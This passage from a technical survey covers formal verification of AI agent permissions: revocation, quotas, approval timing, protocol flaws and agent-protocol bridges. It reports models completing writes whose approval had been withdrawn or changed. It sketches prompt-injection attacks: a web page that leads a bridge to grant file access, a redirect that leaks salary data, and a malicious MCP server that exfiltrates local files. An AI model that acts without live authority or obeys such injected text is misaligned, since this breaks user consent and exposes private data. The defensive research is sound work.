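The March version also allowed limits written as logical expressions, which a child could extend with "and". An added condition could loosen the limit, because "and" binds more tightly than "or" in the expression language. If the parent requires `amount < 100` and the child appends `&& weekday || urgent`, the result permits any amount on an urgent call. The draft therefore required parentheses around every added condition. The June version removes these expressions and text patterns from the core format. Amazon similarly limited Cedar's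 expressive power so that a program could compare rules reliably.

Niyikiza is checking the comparison rules with Alloy for set-based constraints and with the SMT solver Z3 for numerical and structural ones, alongside tests of the software. According to the June draft, Alloy found no counterexample with up to eight constraints and eight values. The work is still in progress, and the draft gives no results for Z3.

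Attenuation limits which calls an agent may make, but not their order or number. Creating a child token also leaves the parent token valid. On the mailing list where Niyikiza announced the draft, Neil (2026) asked what stops the last agent in the chain from replaying a parent token to the agents above it, since only the last token appeared to require proof that its presenter holds the matching key. The draft leaves revocation and human approval to other specifications and recommends short expiry times in the meantime.

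### Revoking a delegated permission

Revocation is difficult to specify because a list of current permissions doesn't show how each agent got them. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two agents. One company gives agent 1 permission to export data, and agent 1 passes it to agent 2. A second company does the same but also gives the permission to agent 2 directly. Both agents can now export data in both companies. If each company then revokes its grant to agent 1, agent 2 loses access in the first company but keeps it in the second.

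A formal model that stores only the set of authorized agents cannot represent this difference, so its revocation step will be wrong in one of the two cases. The model should store grants as a relation from giver to receiver and count an agent as authorized if a chain of grants leads to it from the owner. In Alloy, the set of authorized agents is then `Owner.^grants`.

Choi and colleagues proved that, with one owner and N other parties, at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) different situations share the same list of who can reach whom through grants but respond differently to later events. For ten agents, that is 2^45, or about 35 trillion situations. Distinguishing them requires only 45 yes-or-no values, so the records take little space to store.

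A language model is a poor place to keep grant records. One study tested four open-weight language models on pairs of cases that needed opposite answers after the same revocation. Given a short extract of past events, the models got both answers right in at most two of 16 pairs. When a trusted program also supplied the current decision, they got 15 or 16 pairs right. An enforcement point with complete grant records can make that decision itself.

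### Permissions that run out

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) studies what happens when a developer edits permissions that allow a fixed number of uses. In its example, a task's original list has two permissions, the first for one deletion of file B and the second for one deletion of file A. The enforcement point searches the list in order and counts each call against the first permission that fits and still has uses left.

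A developer then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, the call uses up the widened permission, so the agent can't then delete B, even though that sequence is legitimate. The agent can also delete A twice, which should be forbidden, because the second call uses the other permission. Adding a second permission for A at the end of the list would have a different effect.

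| Calls | Original list | First permission widened | Second A permission added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete A, then B | Allowed | Denied | Allowed |
| Delete B, then A | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Delete A twice | Denied | Allowed | Allowed |
| Delete B twice | Denied | Denied | Denied |

The comparison has to cover sequences of requests, because both lists allow either deletion at the start of the task, so comparing one request at a time would miss the lost sequence. Agenra does this by looking for a simulation, which is a relation between the usage counters of the old and new lists. Whenever the old list allows a call, the new list must allow it too, and the relation must still hold after the call. By induction, the new list then allows every sequence that the old list allowed, whatever its length.

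Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 policy revisions to test this. Agenra certified all 21 that preserved every workflow and none of the 30 that broke at least one, and replaying the calls confirmed each broken workflow. Agenra also certified a real change from an open-source app builder, which had doubled its agent's quota of free messages. The perfect score on the 51 revisions is encouraging, but the researchers chose the cases, so it is weak evidence of how often developers' own edits would get a clear answer.

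A certified revision can still be unsafe. In one example, an agent may email a report once. Raising the quota to two preserves every old workflow but permits a second email, which the task was supposed to forbid. The Lean-checked proofs also assume that the enforcement point handles one call at a time. The office assistant's email cap failed because two calls ran in parallel, so a deployment would have to ensure that calls are handled one at a time.

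Delegating a limited permission adds the problem of deciding who has used it. Two sub-agents can hold identical tokens even though only one use remains, and attenuation doesn't determine which of them may take it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe a failure that occurs even when each worker has its own share. A coordinator may make two paid calls and gives one to each of workers A and B. The failure then takes five steps:

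1. Worker B makes its call.
2. Worker A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The controller decides that A has failed and refunds its share.
4. Worker B spends the refund.
5. A's original payment completes.

Three payments have now been made under the coordinator's permission for two. To prevent this, Zhu and Wang keep A's share reserved until there is reliable evidence of what happened, because a timeout doesn't show that a payment failed. They checked the design with TLA+ within fixed bounds. When they deliberately put the timeout refund back in, the checks detected it.

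### An approval withdrawn too late

Approvals have a similar timing problem. Suppose the office assistant wants to email a customer. An employee approves the message, and the enforcement point checks the approval and passes the message to the mail program. The employee then notices a mistake and withdraws the approval before the message goes out. A small TLA+ description covers this:

```
VARIABLES approval, call, unapproved

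Init == /\ approval = "none"
        /\ call = "waiting"
        /\ unapproved = FALSE

Approve == /\ approval = "none"
           /\ approval' = "live"
           /\ UNCHANGED <<call, unapproved>>

Check == /\ call = "waiting" /\ approval = "live"
         /\ call' = "checked"
         /\ UNCHANGED <<approval, unapproved>>

Revoke == /\ approval = "live"
          /\ approval' = "revoked"
          /\ UNCHANGED <<call, unapproved>>

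Execute == /\ call = "checked"
           /\ call' = "done"
           /\ unapproved' = (approval # "live")
           /\ UNCHANGED approval

Next == Approve \/ Check \/ Revoke \/ Execute

NeverUnapproved == ~unapproved
```

The symbol `#` means "is not equal to". The variable `unapproved` records whether the message went out without a live approval. TLC finds eight reachable states, and the invariant `NeverUnapproved` fails in one of them.

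| `approval` | `call` | `unapproved` | Steps from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | waiting | false | (start) |
| live | waiting | false | Approve |
| revoked | waiting | false | Approve, Revoke |
| live | checked | false | Approve, Check |
| revoked | checked | false | Approve, Check, Revoke |
| live | done | false | Approve, Check, Execute |
| revoked | done | false | Approve, Check, Execute, Revoke |
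| revoked | done | **true** | Approve, Check, Revoke, Execute |

The last two rows differ only in `unapproved`. Without that variable they would be the same state, so no invariant could distinguish the harmless run from the faulty one. The first of the two is harmless because the employee withdrew the approval after the message had gone, and nothing in the permission scheme could have prevented that. The invariant "if the call has executed, it is currently approved" needs no extra variable, but it is the wrong property because it fails in both rows, including the harmless one.

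The property `always (sending implies once approved)`, from the introduction to Alloy, has the opposite weakness. It accepts the faulty run because the employee approved the message at some earlier point. The property needs to check whether the approval was still in effect at execution, which `unapproved` records.

The repair makes `Execute` test the approval and use it up in the same step:

```
Execute == /\ call = "checked" /\ approval = "live"
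           /\ call' = "done"
           /\ approval' = "used"
           /\ unapproved' = (approval # "live")
```

TLC now finds six reachable states, and the invariant holds in all of them. The tempting invariant would fail on the repaired model, because the approval is no longer live after a successful call.

The test alone would fix the revocation problem. Using up the approval prevents a separate problem, a second call going through on the same approval, which an engineer would see only if the description included a second call. The repair also assumes that testing the approval and sending the message can be a single step. That is easy when one database holds both the approval and the thing being changed, but much harder when they are in two separate services.

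### The same gap in deployed agents

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines approval failures in real agents, using 17 security advisories for flaws that vendors had already fixed. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and the other four concern the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code. In five cases, an approval remained in force after something it depended on had changed. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the approval never covered what the agent actually ran.

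| Product | What the user or policy had approved | What ran |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | A script | The script after somebody rewrote it |
| OpenClaw | A queued action | The action after the policy had become stricter |
| OpenClaw | A run on one machine | The run on a different machine |
| Cursor | A command shown on screen | The command with hidden arguments |
| Claude Code | A plugin at a fixed version | The latest code on a branch with the same name |

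If `Revoke` stands for any event that makes an approval invalid, the four-action description would expose only failures of the first kind. To find the others, a description must record what the person approved (the command, its arguments, the machine and the directory) and compare it with what runs.

Santos-Grueiro also examined two widely used agent frameworks, LangChain and the OpenHands development kit. Both can pause a call for approval, but neither rechecks the approval or the state of the outside world when it runs the call. In one experiment, five language models worked on support tickets through LangChain, and the ticket or the approval changed while a call was waiting. LangChain applied all 28 affected writes. The models could not have prevented this, because LangChain gave them no turn between the change and the write. In matched runs, Santos-Grueiro added an adapter that rechecks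 the approval and the ticket just before the tool runs, and it blocked all 28.

The problem also arose without any outside change. Each of the five language models at least once proposed two edits together, and both were approved for version 7 of a ticket. The first edit created version 8, and LangChain then applied the second even though it had been approved for version 7.

These writes were unauthorized under rules that Santos-Grueiro supplied, which tie each approval to one version of the ticket. A team with looser rules might allow some of them. The strict rules also had a drawback, which was that a change to a field the agent had never read could block a write. The study doesn't estimate how often such failures happen in practice, and most of its advisories come from one product. It does show that the gap exists in current software and that a late check can close it.

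Telling the agent about a change helps, but not reliably. In another experiment with 36 changes, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 tasks without authority when it received no signal and one after a notice. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30 with no signal and none after a notice. Google's smaller Gemma 4 31B still completed ten after a notice. A notice also cannot help if the change comes after the language model's last turn.

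Santos-Grueiro's proposed rule, commit-time authorization, is that at the moment a change becomes permanent, at least one complete and current justification must cover exactly that change. The word "one" is important. Suppose a manager gives approval 3 for version 7 of a ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and the manager gives approval 4 for that version but later revokes it. Approval 3 is still live. Compare two ways to write the check in Alloy:

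```
(some a: Approval | live[a]) and (some a: Approval | current[a])

some a: Approval | live[a] and current[a]
```

The first line accepts a change to version 8, because approval 3 is live and approval 4 matches the current version. The second line rejects it, because no single approval meets both conditions. The two lines always give the same result when there is only one approval, so a test with one approval would not reveal the difference. Santos-Grueiro found this fault only in cases built to contain it, so there is no evidence yet of how common it is.

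When one service stores the approval and another makes the change, the study uses a reservation, a single-use permit that the approval service issues for one exact change and that expires soon. The second service uses up the permit in the same step as the change. A proof in Lean shows that a successful change must match the permit and happen before a bounded deadline. Revoking the original approval doesn't cancel a permit already issued, so a withdrawn approval can still take effect for a short time. A shorter expiry time narrows this window but makes more legitimate calls fail when the system is busy. Checking added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds.

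### OpenClaw's TLA+ suite

OpenClaw is one of the few deployed agents with published claims about formal models of its permissions. It takes instructions through chat apps and can run commands on its owner's devices, so controlling who can reach it and what it may run is critical. OpenClaw's *Formal verification (security models)* lists 18 TLC checks that should pass and 17 that should fail.

| Area | Main claims | Should pass | Should fail |
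|---|---|---|---|
| Network exposure | Opening the agent to the network without a password can allow remote takeover; a password or token blocks unauthenticated attackers | 2 | 1 |
| Running commands on devices | A command must be on an allowlist and have live approval if the owner requires it; nobody can reuse an approval | 2 | 2 |
| Pairing new contacts | Requests expire, and the number waiting stays under a cap, even when requests overlap | 6 | 6 |
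| Group chats | An unauthorized control command can't get around the rule that the agent responds only when mentioned | 1 | 1 |
| Session isolation | Messages from different people stay in separate sessions unless the configuration joins them | 3 | 3 |
| Incoming events | Retries don't make the agent process an event twice, and messages split from one event keep its identity | 4 | 4 |

The checks that should fail use deliberately broken variants. One tests and updates the pairing cap in two separate steps, the same fault TLC found in the office assistant's email cap. If TLC finds no problem in the broken variant, the check is too weak to detect the bug it was written for. In the approval example, the eight-state version is the broken variant and the six-state version is the one that should pass. Keeping both versions takes very little work and protects against a check that passes for the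 wrong reason.

For tool gating, vignesh07's *clawdbot-formal-models* repository, which uses OpenClaw's earlier name, describes a script that reads tool groups and alternative tool names from OpenClaw's policy code. If a group called "files" gains a tool in OpenClaw, for example, the script can add that tool to the formal models' data, so nobody has to copy it by hand. A planned step would make the automatic tests fail when the lists in OpenClaw and the models differ.

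By OpenClaw's own account, its formal models cover only selected high-risk paths through the program, and the code may diverge from them. A passing result applies only to the states TLC explored, and some claims assume that the owner has configured the system correctly. The checks do not run automatically when the main code changes, and outsiders can't currently repeat them because the repository that held the formal models is no longer publicly accessible.

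The claims about session isolation have also changed. An earlier page, OpenClaw's *Formal verification*, claimed that direct messages go to isolated sessions by default. According to the current page, the default puts all of an owner's direct messages in one shared session, and an owner who expects messages from several people must choose an isolating setting. The corresponding checks have the same names on both pages. Without the repository, nobody outside the project can tell whether the formal model changed along with the claim.

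The list of claims also helps explain how a project with a TLA+ suite could have so many approval flaws. The suite's claims about approvals are that an approval must exist when required and that nobody can use it twice. Most of the OpenClaw advisories in Santos-Grueiro's study concern a different requirement, that the command that runs must be the one somebody approved. None of the published claims covers this requirement, so every check could pass while those flaws were present.

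### When installation order matters

Some permission flaws depend on events that happen long before any call. Bagheri, Kang, Malek and Jackson used Alloy to find one in Android and reported it in *Detection of Design Flaws in the Android Permission Protocol through Bounded Verification* (2015). They examined the operating system's own rules, whereas COVERT searched for dangerous combinations of apps.

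An Android app can define its own permission to protect its functions. A bank's app might define one that Android grants only to apps signed by the same bank. Other apps refer to the permission by name. At the time, if two apps defined a permission with the same name, Android kept the first definition and ignored the second.

An attacker could exploit this by getting a malicious app onto the phone before the bank's app. The malicious app defines a permission with the same name as the bank's, marks it as harmless and requests it, and Android grants it. When the user later installs the bank's app, Android ignores the bank's stricter definition. The malicious app already holds a permission with the right name, so it can use the protected functions. If the user installs the bank's app first, the attack fails.

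A reviewer who reads either app alone will see nothing wrong with the bank's definition, and a tester who always installs the bank's app first will never trigger the flaw. The Alloy description included installation as a step that changes the system, so the search covered both installation orders. The researchers confirmed with real apps that the flaw could let an attacker bypass permission checks. Android 5.0 and later versions block the installation of a second app that defines an existing permission unless the same developer signed both apps.

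Agents face a similar risk when permissions refer to tools by name, because two servers can each offer a tool called `search_files`. Niyikiza's draft recommends full web-style identifiers so that a permission for one server's tool doesn't also apply to another's. A formal model can show whether short names are safe if it includes connecting a new server as a step.

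## Checking protocols and combinations of protocols

Programs exchange messages to connect a server, delegate a token or return a tool's result. A protocol fixes the form and order of those messages, so a flaw in it can affect every product that follows it. Researchers were searching protocols for flaws long before AI agents existed. They assume that the attacker may take any available action, much as the earlier sections assume about the language model.

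### An attacker who controls the network

Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described the standard attacker in 1983. This attacker can read, block, and replay any message on the network and forge new messages in anyone's name, but cannot break encryption. Paulson (2022) explains in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* that no protocol could be secure if encryption failed, so the analysis concentrates on attacks that do not require breaking encryption.

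What the attacker can send depends on what the attacker has seen. Lowe, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, writes B ⊢ m if an attacker who has seen the set of messages B can produce the message m. A few rules define this relation:

- The attacker can produce any message in B.
- The attacker can join two messages, or split a joined message into its parts.
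- With a message m and a key k, the attacker can produce m encrypted with k.
- With an encrypted message and the matching decryption key, the attacker can recover m.

At each step of the search, the attacker may send anything these rules allow.

### Lowe's attack

In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two parties, A and B, confirm each other's identity using public keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with B's public key, but only B can decrypt it. Lowe studied the three messages that remain once both parties have each other's keys. Here {x}B means x encrypted with B's public key, and Na and Nb are nonces, random numbers that A and B generate for a single run.

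1. A → B: {Na, A}B
2. B → A: {Na, Nb}A
3. A → B: {Nb}B

The second message should convince A that it is talking to B, because only B could have read Na. The third should convince B that it is talking to A, because only A could have read Nb.

Lowe described A, B and an attacker I in CSP, a notation for processes that exchange messages, and searched the description with a model checker called FDR. FDR confirmed that A never completes a run with B unless B took part, but found a counterexample to the claim that B never completes a run with A unless A took part. In the counterexample, A willingly starts a run with I, an ordinary user of the network with its own key.

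| Step | Message | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → I: {Na, A}I | I decrypts the message and learns Na |
| 2 | I, posing as A → B: {Na, A}B | B believes that A wants to talk |
| 3 | B → A: {Na, Nb}A | I intercepts the reply but can't read it |
| 4 | I → A: {Na, Nb}A | A takes it for I's reply to step 1 |
| 5 | A → I: {Nb}I | A has decrypted Nb and sends it to I |
| 6 | I, posing as A → B: {Nb}B | B concludes that it is talking to A |

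The attacker, I, doesn't need to steal a key because A acts as a confused deputy and decrypts Nb for I. A does this because nothing in B's message identifies B as the sender. Lowe's fix adds B's name to the second message, making it {Na, Nb, B}A. In step 4, A would then see B's name where it expected I's, and stop.

The protocol had been in print for 17 years before anyone broke it, and an incorrect proof of it had been published in that time. FDR found no attack on the repaired version with one A and one B, each taking part in a single run. Lowe then proved by hand that an attack on a system of any size would imply an attack on this small one.

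### Attacks through the browser

Most web attackers do not control the network, but anyone can run a website and wait for visitors. A visitor's browser will then send requests to other sites for the attacker, with the visitor's login cookies attached.

In *Towards a Formal Foundation of Web Security* (2010), Akhawe, Barth and colleagues described this setting in about 2,000 lines of Alloy. Their model covers browsers, servers, scripts, cookies and redirects (replies that tell a browser to repeat its request at another address), and it records the cause of every request. The main property, session integrity, requires that the attacker never appear in the chain of causes behind a request that an honest server acts on. For each of five security mechanisms, they added 20 to 214 lines and used Alloy to search for a violation of session integrity or of a rule that existing websites rely on.

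| Mechanism | Counterexample | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Origin header, which names the site behind a request | An honest site sends a request to the attacker's site, which redirects it back with the honest site's name still attached | Known |
| Cross-origin sharing, where a browser asks a site's permission before sending unusual requests | The site redirects the question to the attacker's server, which says yes | Known |
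| Referer validation, which rejects most requests that come from other sites | A visitor follows a link from the honest site to the attacker's, which redirects the visitor back | New |
| HTML5 forms, which could send storage and deletion requests only to their own site | The attacker's form sends one to the attacker's site, which redirects it to an honest site | New |
| WebAuth, a university login system | The attacker logs in, stops before the last step, and gives the final link to a victim, whose browser is then logged in as the attacker | New |

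Alloy found each design flaw in between 40 seconds and 11 minutes, searching cases with at most eight objects of each kind. Akhawe and colleagues reproduced the WebAuth attack on Stanford's system, and the HTML5 working group adopted their fix, which stops browsers from following redirects of such requests. Hundreds of experts had reviewed HTML5 without noticing the problem.

Four of the five attacks use a redirect. An earlier study had also checked Referer validation with Alloy and concluded that it was secure, but its model did not include redirects, so the check could not find attacks that use them.

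The office assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose `fetch_url` may still visit a short list of sites after a private read, as suggested in the section on data flows, and one of those sites has a page that redirects visitors to whatever address appears in the link. Akhawe and colleagues found such pages to be remarkably common. The assistant could request that page with `attacker.example/?q=` and a line from the salary file in the link. The enforcement point would check only the request to the listed site, and the redirect would send the salary text to the attacker. A formal model that treats a fetch as a single request to a single server cannot represent this leak.

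MCP's authorization uses OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user give one service access to an account on another without sharing the password. *Formal verification of OAuth 2.0 using alloy framework* (Pai, Sharma and colleagues, 2011) models the protocol in Alloy by tracking which values each party can learn. The analysis found a vulnerability that was already known, so it shows that Alloy can express the protocol but is weak evidence that Alloy would find something new. According to *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0* (Fett, Küsters and Schmitz, 2016), earlier formal models of OAuth left out many features of the web. Fett and colleagues used a much more detailed model and found attacks that nobody had reported.

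### Chord, a protocol that failed without an attacker

Ordinary failures can also break a protocol. Chord, published in 2001, lets a changing group of computers share data without a central server. The members are numbered and form a ring in numerical order. Each keeps a pointer to its successor, the next member in the ring, and a list of backups in case the successor fails. The papers that introduced Chord advertised "provable correctness", and one of them listed properties that the ring should always have.

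Zave, in *Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord*, wrote the protocol in about 100 lines of Alloy. None of the seven properties was an invariant of the original version. Two members are enough to break the ring apart:

1. Members 25 and 60 form a ring. Each has the other as its successor and, because the ring is so small, itself as its backup.
2. Member 31 joins after 25, and member 19 joins after 60. The old members change their successors but have not yet refreshed their backups.
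3. Members 31 and 19 both fail.
4. Members 25 and 60 each fall back on their backup, which is themselves.

There are now two rings with one member each, and the protocol has no way to rejoin them.

The counterexamples involve few members but many events. A typical one takes about 20 events, and Alloy could search sequences of fewer than five. Zave used Alloy to find single events that broke a proposed invariant, worked backward by hand to construct the full sequence, and then confirmed it with Alloy. An automatic search from the starting state alone would have missed most of these failures.

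Critics replied that programmers had already fixed the obvious flaws and that the others were too unlikely to matter. Zave (2016), in *Reasoning about Identifier Spaces*, answered that some published implementations still contained the flaws, and that failures in such systems are hard to trace to a cause. The paper also gave a corrected protocol with an inductive invariant of two conditions: every list must contain at least one live member, and at least r + 1 members must be ones that no list skips over, where r is the number of entries in each list. Chord had always started with a single member, which violates the second condition. Alloy checked the repair for networks of limited size, and a hand proof covers the rest. Developers at Amazon have credited the Chord findings with persuading them that formal methods work on real distributed systems.

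### From agent specifications to TLA+

In *AgentRFC* (March 2026), Zheng and Zhang checked five agent protocols with TLC: MCP; A2A, Google's protocol for passing tasks between agents; ANP, which existed only as a white paper; the Agent Communication Protocol; and the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents.

The specifications are written in English, so most of the work lies in translating them:

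1. The researchers collect the documents for a protocol and rank them. Binding text outranks data schemas, diagrams and sample code, and any conflict goes on record as an ambiguity.
2. They extract each clause that affects behavior and note its strength: "must", "should", "may" or not specified. Eight MCP documents gave 37 clauses.
3. They turn the clauses into records that state who acts, what triggers the action, what has to be true beforehand, what changes, and which clause or assumption justifies it.
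4. They convert each record into a TLA+ step. The trigger and preconditions restrict when the step can happen, and the changes become primed variables.

Closing a session shows how a gap in the text becomes a counterexample. The step sets `session_state[s]` to "CLOSED". If no clause requires anyone to revoke the session's credentials at that point, the step leaves them unchanged. One invariant requires a closed session's credentials to be revoked, so TLC reports a violation as soon as a session closes.

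The invariants come from 11 principles. Zheng and Zhang wrote these themselves and then looked up how strongly each specification requires them.

| Principle | What it requires | Example of its status |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Every participant proves who it is | |
| Capability attestation | Signatures tie a list of tools to the agent that offers them | MCP: not specified |
| Delegation | No agent delegates more than it has | A2A: not specified |
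| Prompt integrity | Outside text cannot change the agent's instructions | MCP: must |
| Consent | The user explicitly approves sensitive operations | MCP: should |
| Audit | Every operation leaves a record | MCP: should |
| Safe failure | Errors lead to the most restrictive behavior | MCP: must |
| Credentials | Closing a session revokes its credentials | MCP: should |
| Message format | Every message has a defined structure | ANP: not specified |
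| Session lifecycle | The rules cover suspension, resumption and errors | ANP: not specified |
| Composition | Properties survive when protocols are combined | |

The delegation invariant for A2A resembles attenuation:

```
\A a1, a2 \in AgentID :
  a1 # a2 => delegation[a1][a2] \subseteq original_caps[a1]
```

Under the invariant, an agent may delegate to another agent only capabilities it had originally. If the set of original capabilities never changes, as its name suggests, this is stricter than attenuation. Suppose a coordinator lets a file agent read one folder, and the file agent passes that right to a helper. Niyikiza's tokens would allow this because the right has not grown, but the invariant fails because the file agent did not have the right originally. A counterexample to this invariant may therefore be an ordinary chain of delegation.

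The audit invariant is too loose. It requires only that there be at least as many audit records as messages, so logging one call twice makes up for not logging another. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) avoids this in a separate set of rules for MCP-style systems, which require the record of a refused call to belong to that specific attempt.

TLC found 33 violations across five protocols and 11 principles. Zheng and Zhang checked the Agent Communication Protocol against only seven of the principles, and it failed four. Because at least one protocol has results for fewer than 11 principles, the overall failure rate is not exactly 60% (33 of 55).

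### Two protocols and a bridge

Agents often use several protocols at once, through a program that belongs to none of them, which Zheng and Zhang call a bridge. They wrote five more TLA+ descriptions, each combining two protocols or two servers, and checked 21 invariants. TLC found violations of 20, and the other held by construction. When one tool server passed calls on to another, which they describe as the most widely deployed pattern, all five invariants failed. In another combination, an operation that required the user's consent under one protocol went through a second protocol that had no consent step.

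Their main example joins MCP to A2A. Suppose the office assistant gets its tools through MCP and gives browsing tasks to a web agent through A2A. The bridge reads tool results and decides what to delegate. A much smaller description than theirs is enough to show the problem:

```
VARIABLES tainted, webAgent

Granted    == {"browse"}
Everything == {"browse", "files"}

Init == /\ tainted = FALSE
        /\ webAgent = {}

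ToolResult == /\ tainted' = TRUE
              /\ UNCHANGED webAgent

Delegate ==
  /\ webAgent' \in SUBSET (IF tainted THEN Everything ELSE Granted)
  /\ UNCHANGED tainted

Next == ToolResult \/ Delegate

NoLeakage == tainted => webAgent \subseteq Granted
```

`SUBSET S` is the set of all subsets of S. The variable `tainted` becomes true when a tool result containing an attacker's instructions reaches the bridge. From then on, the bridge may delegate anything it has, including access to files. `NoLeakage` follows one of Zheng and Zhang's invariants, which requires that a compromise on the MCP side not give any A2A agent more than its original grant.

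TLC finds six reachable states, and the invariant fails in two of them. The shortest trace has two steps: a tool result arrives, and the bridge gives the web agent access to files. In a real system, the result might be a web page with a line telling the assistant that the web agent needs the salary folder to finish its task.

If the A2A side refuses any delegation beyond `Granted`, whatever state the bridge is in, the description has four reachable states and the invariant holds in all of them. The bridge itself needs no additional checks.

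That repair casts some doubt on *AgentRFC*'s claim that analyzing the protocols one at a time could not detect any of the 20 violations. The separate check of A2A had already found that nothing stops an agent from delegating too much. The combined description adds how a stranger can cause this, which is useful because a team might accept loose delegation among its own agents until it learns that any web page can trigger it. But fixing A2A's delegation rule alone would also have prevented a stranger from doing so.

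### How much the violations prove

A "violation" in these results can mean that a protocol breaks its own rules or merely that its specification omits something Zheng and Zhang consider important. They anticipated this objection and sorted the properties into four categories.

| Category | Basis for the requirement | What a violation means |
|---|---|---|
| Mandated | The specification says "must" | The standard's own rule is broken |
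| Recommended | The specification says "should" | The protocol lacks some protection |
| Hardening | One of the 11 principles, where the specification is silent | The design has a gap |
| Completeness | The researchers' list of layers that a full protocol needs | Part of the protocol is missing or vague |

They also sort the counterexamples into categories for errors in the formal model, for faults in the specification, the software or both, and for ambiguous wording. ANP has the largest share of ambiguous cases. They advise reporting hardening violations to a protocol's maintainers as feature requests.

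This reply is sound in principle, but *AgentRFC* doesn't give the number of violations in each category, so its total of 33 is hard to interpret. Zheng and Zhang classify nine examples in a table, and only two are based on a "must". One of these concerns MCP's old rule that servers must sanitize tool outputs, which the official software toolkit did not implement at all. No server could fully comply with that rule, because no filter reliably removes prompt injections.

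TLC's search adds little when a specification omits a requirement. If no clause requires an audit record, the formal model will contain a step without one, and TLC will find it immediately, but a careful reader of the 37 clauses would also find the omission.

Some omissions in a protocol also matter more than others. Liu points out that MCP doesn't prohibit access checks in a server or gateway, and that a publicly visible list of tools isn't a vulnerability in itself. In Liu's tests, two independently built enforcement points applied the same eight rules to MCP-style calls. Each blocked all 18 scripted attacks and allowed all 25 legitimate tasks to finish, so a deployment can supply protection that the protocol leaves out. The gap in the Agent Client Protocol is more worrying. It lets coding agents write files through the editor but doesn't limit where, so an injected instruction could plant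 a script that runs the next time the developer commits changes.

The searches covered only two or three agents with two capabilities, so the properties that passed, including the one composition invariant that held, might still fail in larger configurations. This limit doesn't affect the violations.

The larger problem is that outsiders can't examine most of the evidence. Zheng and Zhang withheld the full traces until the affected projects had time to respond. Their introduction mentions 42 tests that replay traces on real software and confirm violations, but a later passage describes that testing as still in progress. One composition invariant requires that a gap in one protocol not correlate with changes in the other, and without the TLA+ text, readers can't tell whether a harmless change would break it. For now, the 20 failures are good reasons to examine a bridge, but they don't establish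 that any particular product is vulnerable.

### Later studies and a changed MCP

No complete version of *AgentRFC* with the withheld traces seems to have appeared. The closest successor is *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (June 2026), which covers the same five protocols with TLA+ under a new framework called AgentThread. Its opening example needs only MCP. A malicious server returns a result with a hidden instruction, and the agent then uses a second server to read a local file and sends the contents back through the first. Zha and colleagues' scanner would have missed this attack because it looks at one server at a time.

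In September, *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) reported on four protocols that let agents make payments. It used Tamarin, a cryptographic protocol verifier that can reason about an unlimited number of runs. Zheng and Zhang had chosen TLC instead because they wanted to check properties such as consent and to get traces they could turn into tests. In the payment study, Tamarin settles all 529 claims in 100 seconds. Of these, 269 are claims that a given run is possible, 159 are properties that hold, and 101 are properties that fail, as expected.

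For each failure, the payment study also gives a corrected or stricter version of the property, which Tamarin proves. This shows that the failures didn't occur because the requirements were impossible to meet. *AgentRFC*'s 33 violations would have been more convincing if it had also reported repaired protocols that pass its checks.

MCP has changed since March. *AgentRFC* cites the first version of the specification, from November 2024, and warns that its results apply only to the versions it examined. The fifth version came out on July 28, 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads of MCP's software toolkits at more than 400 million that day. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), this version removes sessions from the protocol. Servers now rely on handles to track state between calls.

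As a result, the credentials invariant no longer tests anything in MCP. It requires that closed sessions have revoked credentials, so it holds in every state if the protocol has no sessions to close. A TLC check that used to fail would now pass, although a server might still accept an old handle long after the task has ended. A replacement invariant would have to specify when a handle or token stops working and who may present it.

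Other gaps have narrowed. When a server pauses a call to ask for approval, it can give the client saved state to return with the answer. Liu reports that servers must now protect this state against tampering if it affects authorization, and must accept it only once if the operation may happen only once. Tying the state to a particular user, request and expiry time is only recommended. For audits, PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* describes standard fields that let a company trace a call from the agent's application through an MCP server to whatever that server calls next. A bridge would appear in the trace if it copied those fields, but dropping them would still leave a gap.

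## What a search of limited size can show

Most of the checks so far that found no flaws were limited in size. Zheng and Zhang searched for flaws among only two or three agents, and the check that the repaired office assistant passed covered only four steps. The value of such a result depends on how large a counterexample is usually needed to reveal a flaw.

### The small scope hypothesis

According to the small scope hypothesis, most flawed designs that people write have at least one counterexample within a small scope. The hypothesis does not specify how small, and a particular flawed design may be an exception. An engineer who searches up to size n and finds no counterexample knows only that the design satisfies the property being checked or that its smallest counterexample is larger than n.

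A clean search doesn't prove a design safe, even if the hypothesis is true. Suppose half of all designs are flawed and nine flaws in ten show up within the scope. Out of 100 designs, 50 are sound and five have a flaw that the search misses, so about 9% of the designs with a clean result (5 of 55) are still flawed. The search is well worth an afternoon's work because a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 50% to 9%.

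There is also no general method for choosing a safe n. In *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs*, Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues (2012) studied a simple class of logic programs, whose rules have the form "an address is on a list if it is on a list inside that list". They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such program and every n, whether passing all tests of size n guarantees that the program is correct. The case for the hypothesis therefore has to be empirical.

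### Evidence from planted faults

The usual experiment is to plant faults in working programs and measure how large an input has to be to expose them. In *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, which expands an unpublished 2002 draft by Andoni and others, Marinov, Andoni and colleagues made 200 to 300 faulty versions of each of ten data structures, such as search trees, heaps and linked lists. Each version had one operator, variable or method call changed. They then ran every valid input up to a given size through the original and the faulty versions and compared the results.

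| Data structure | Scope | Inputs | Faulty versions detected |
|---|---|---|---|
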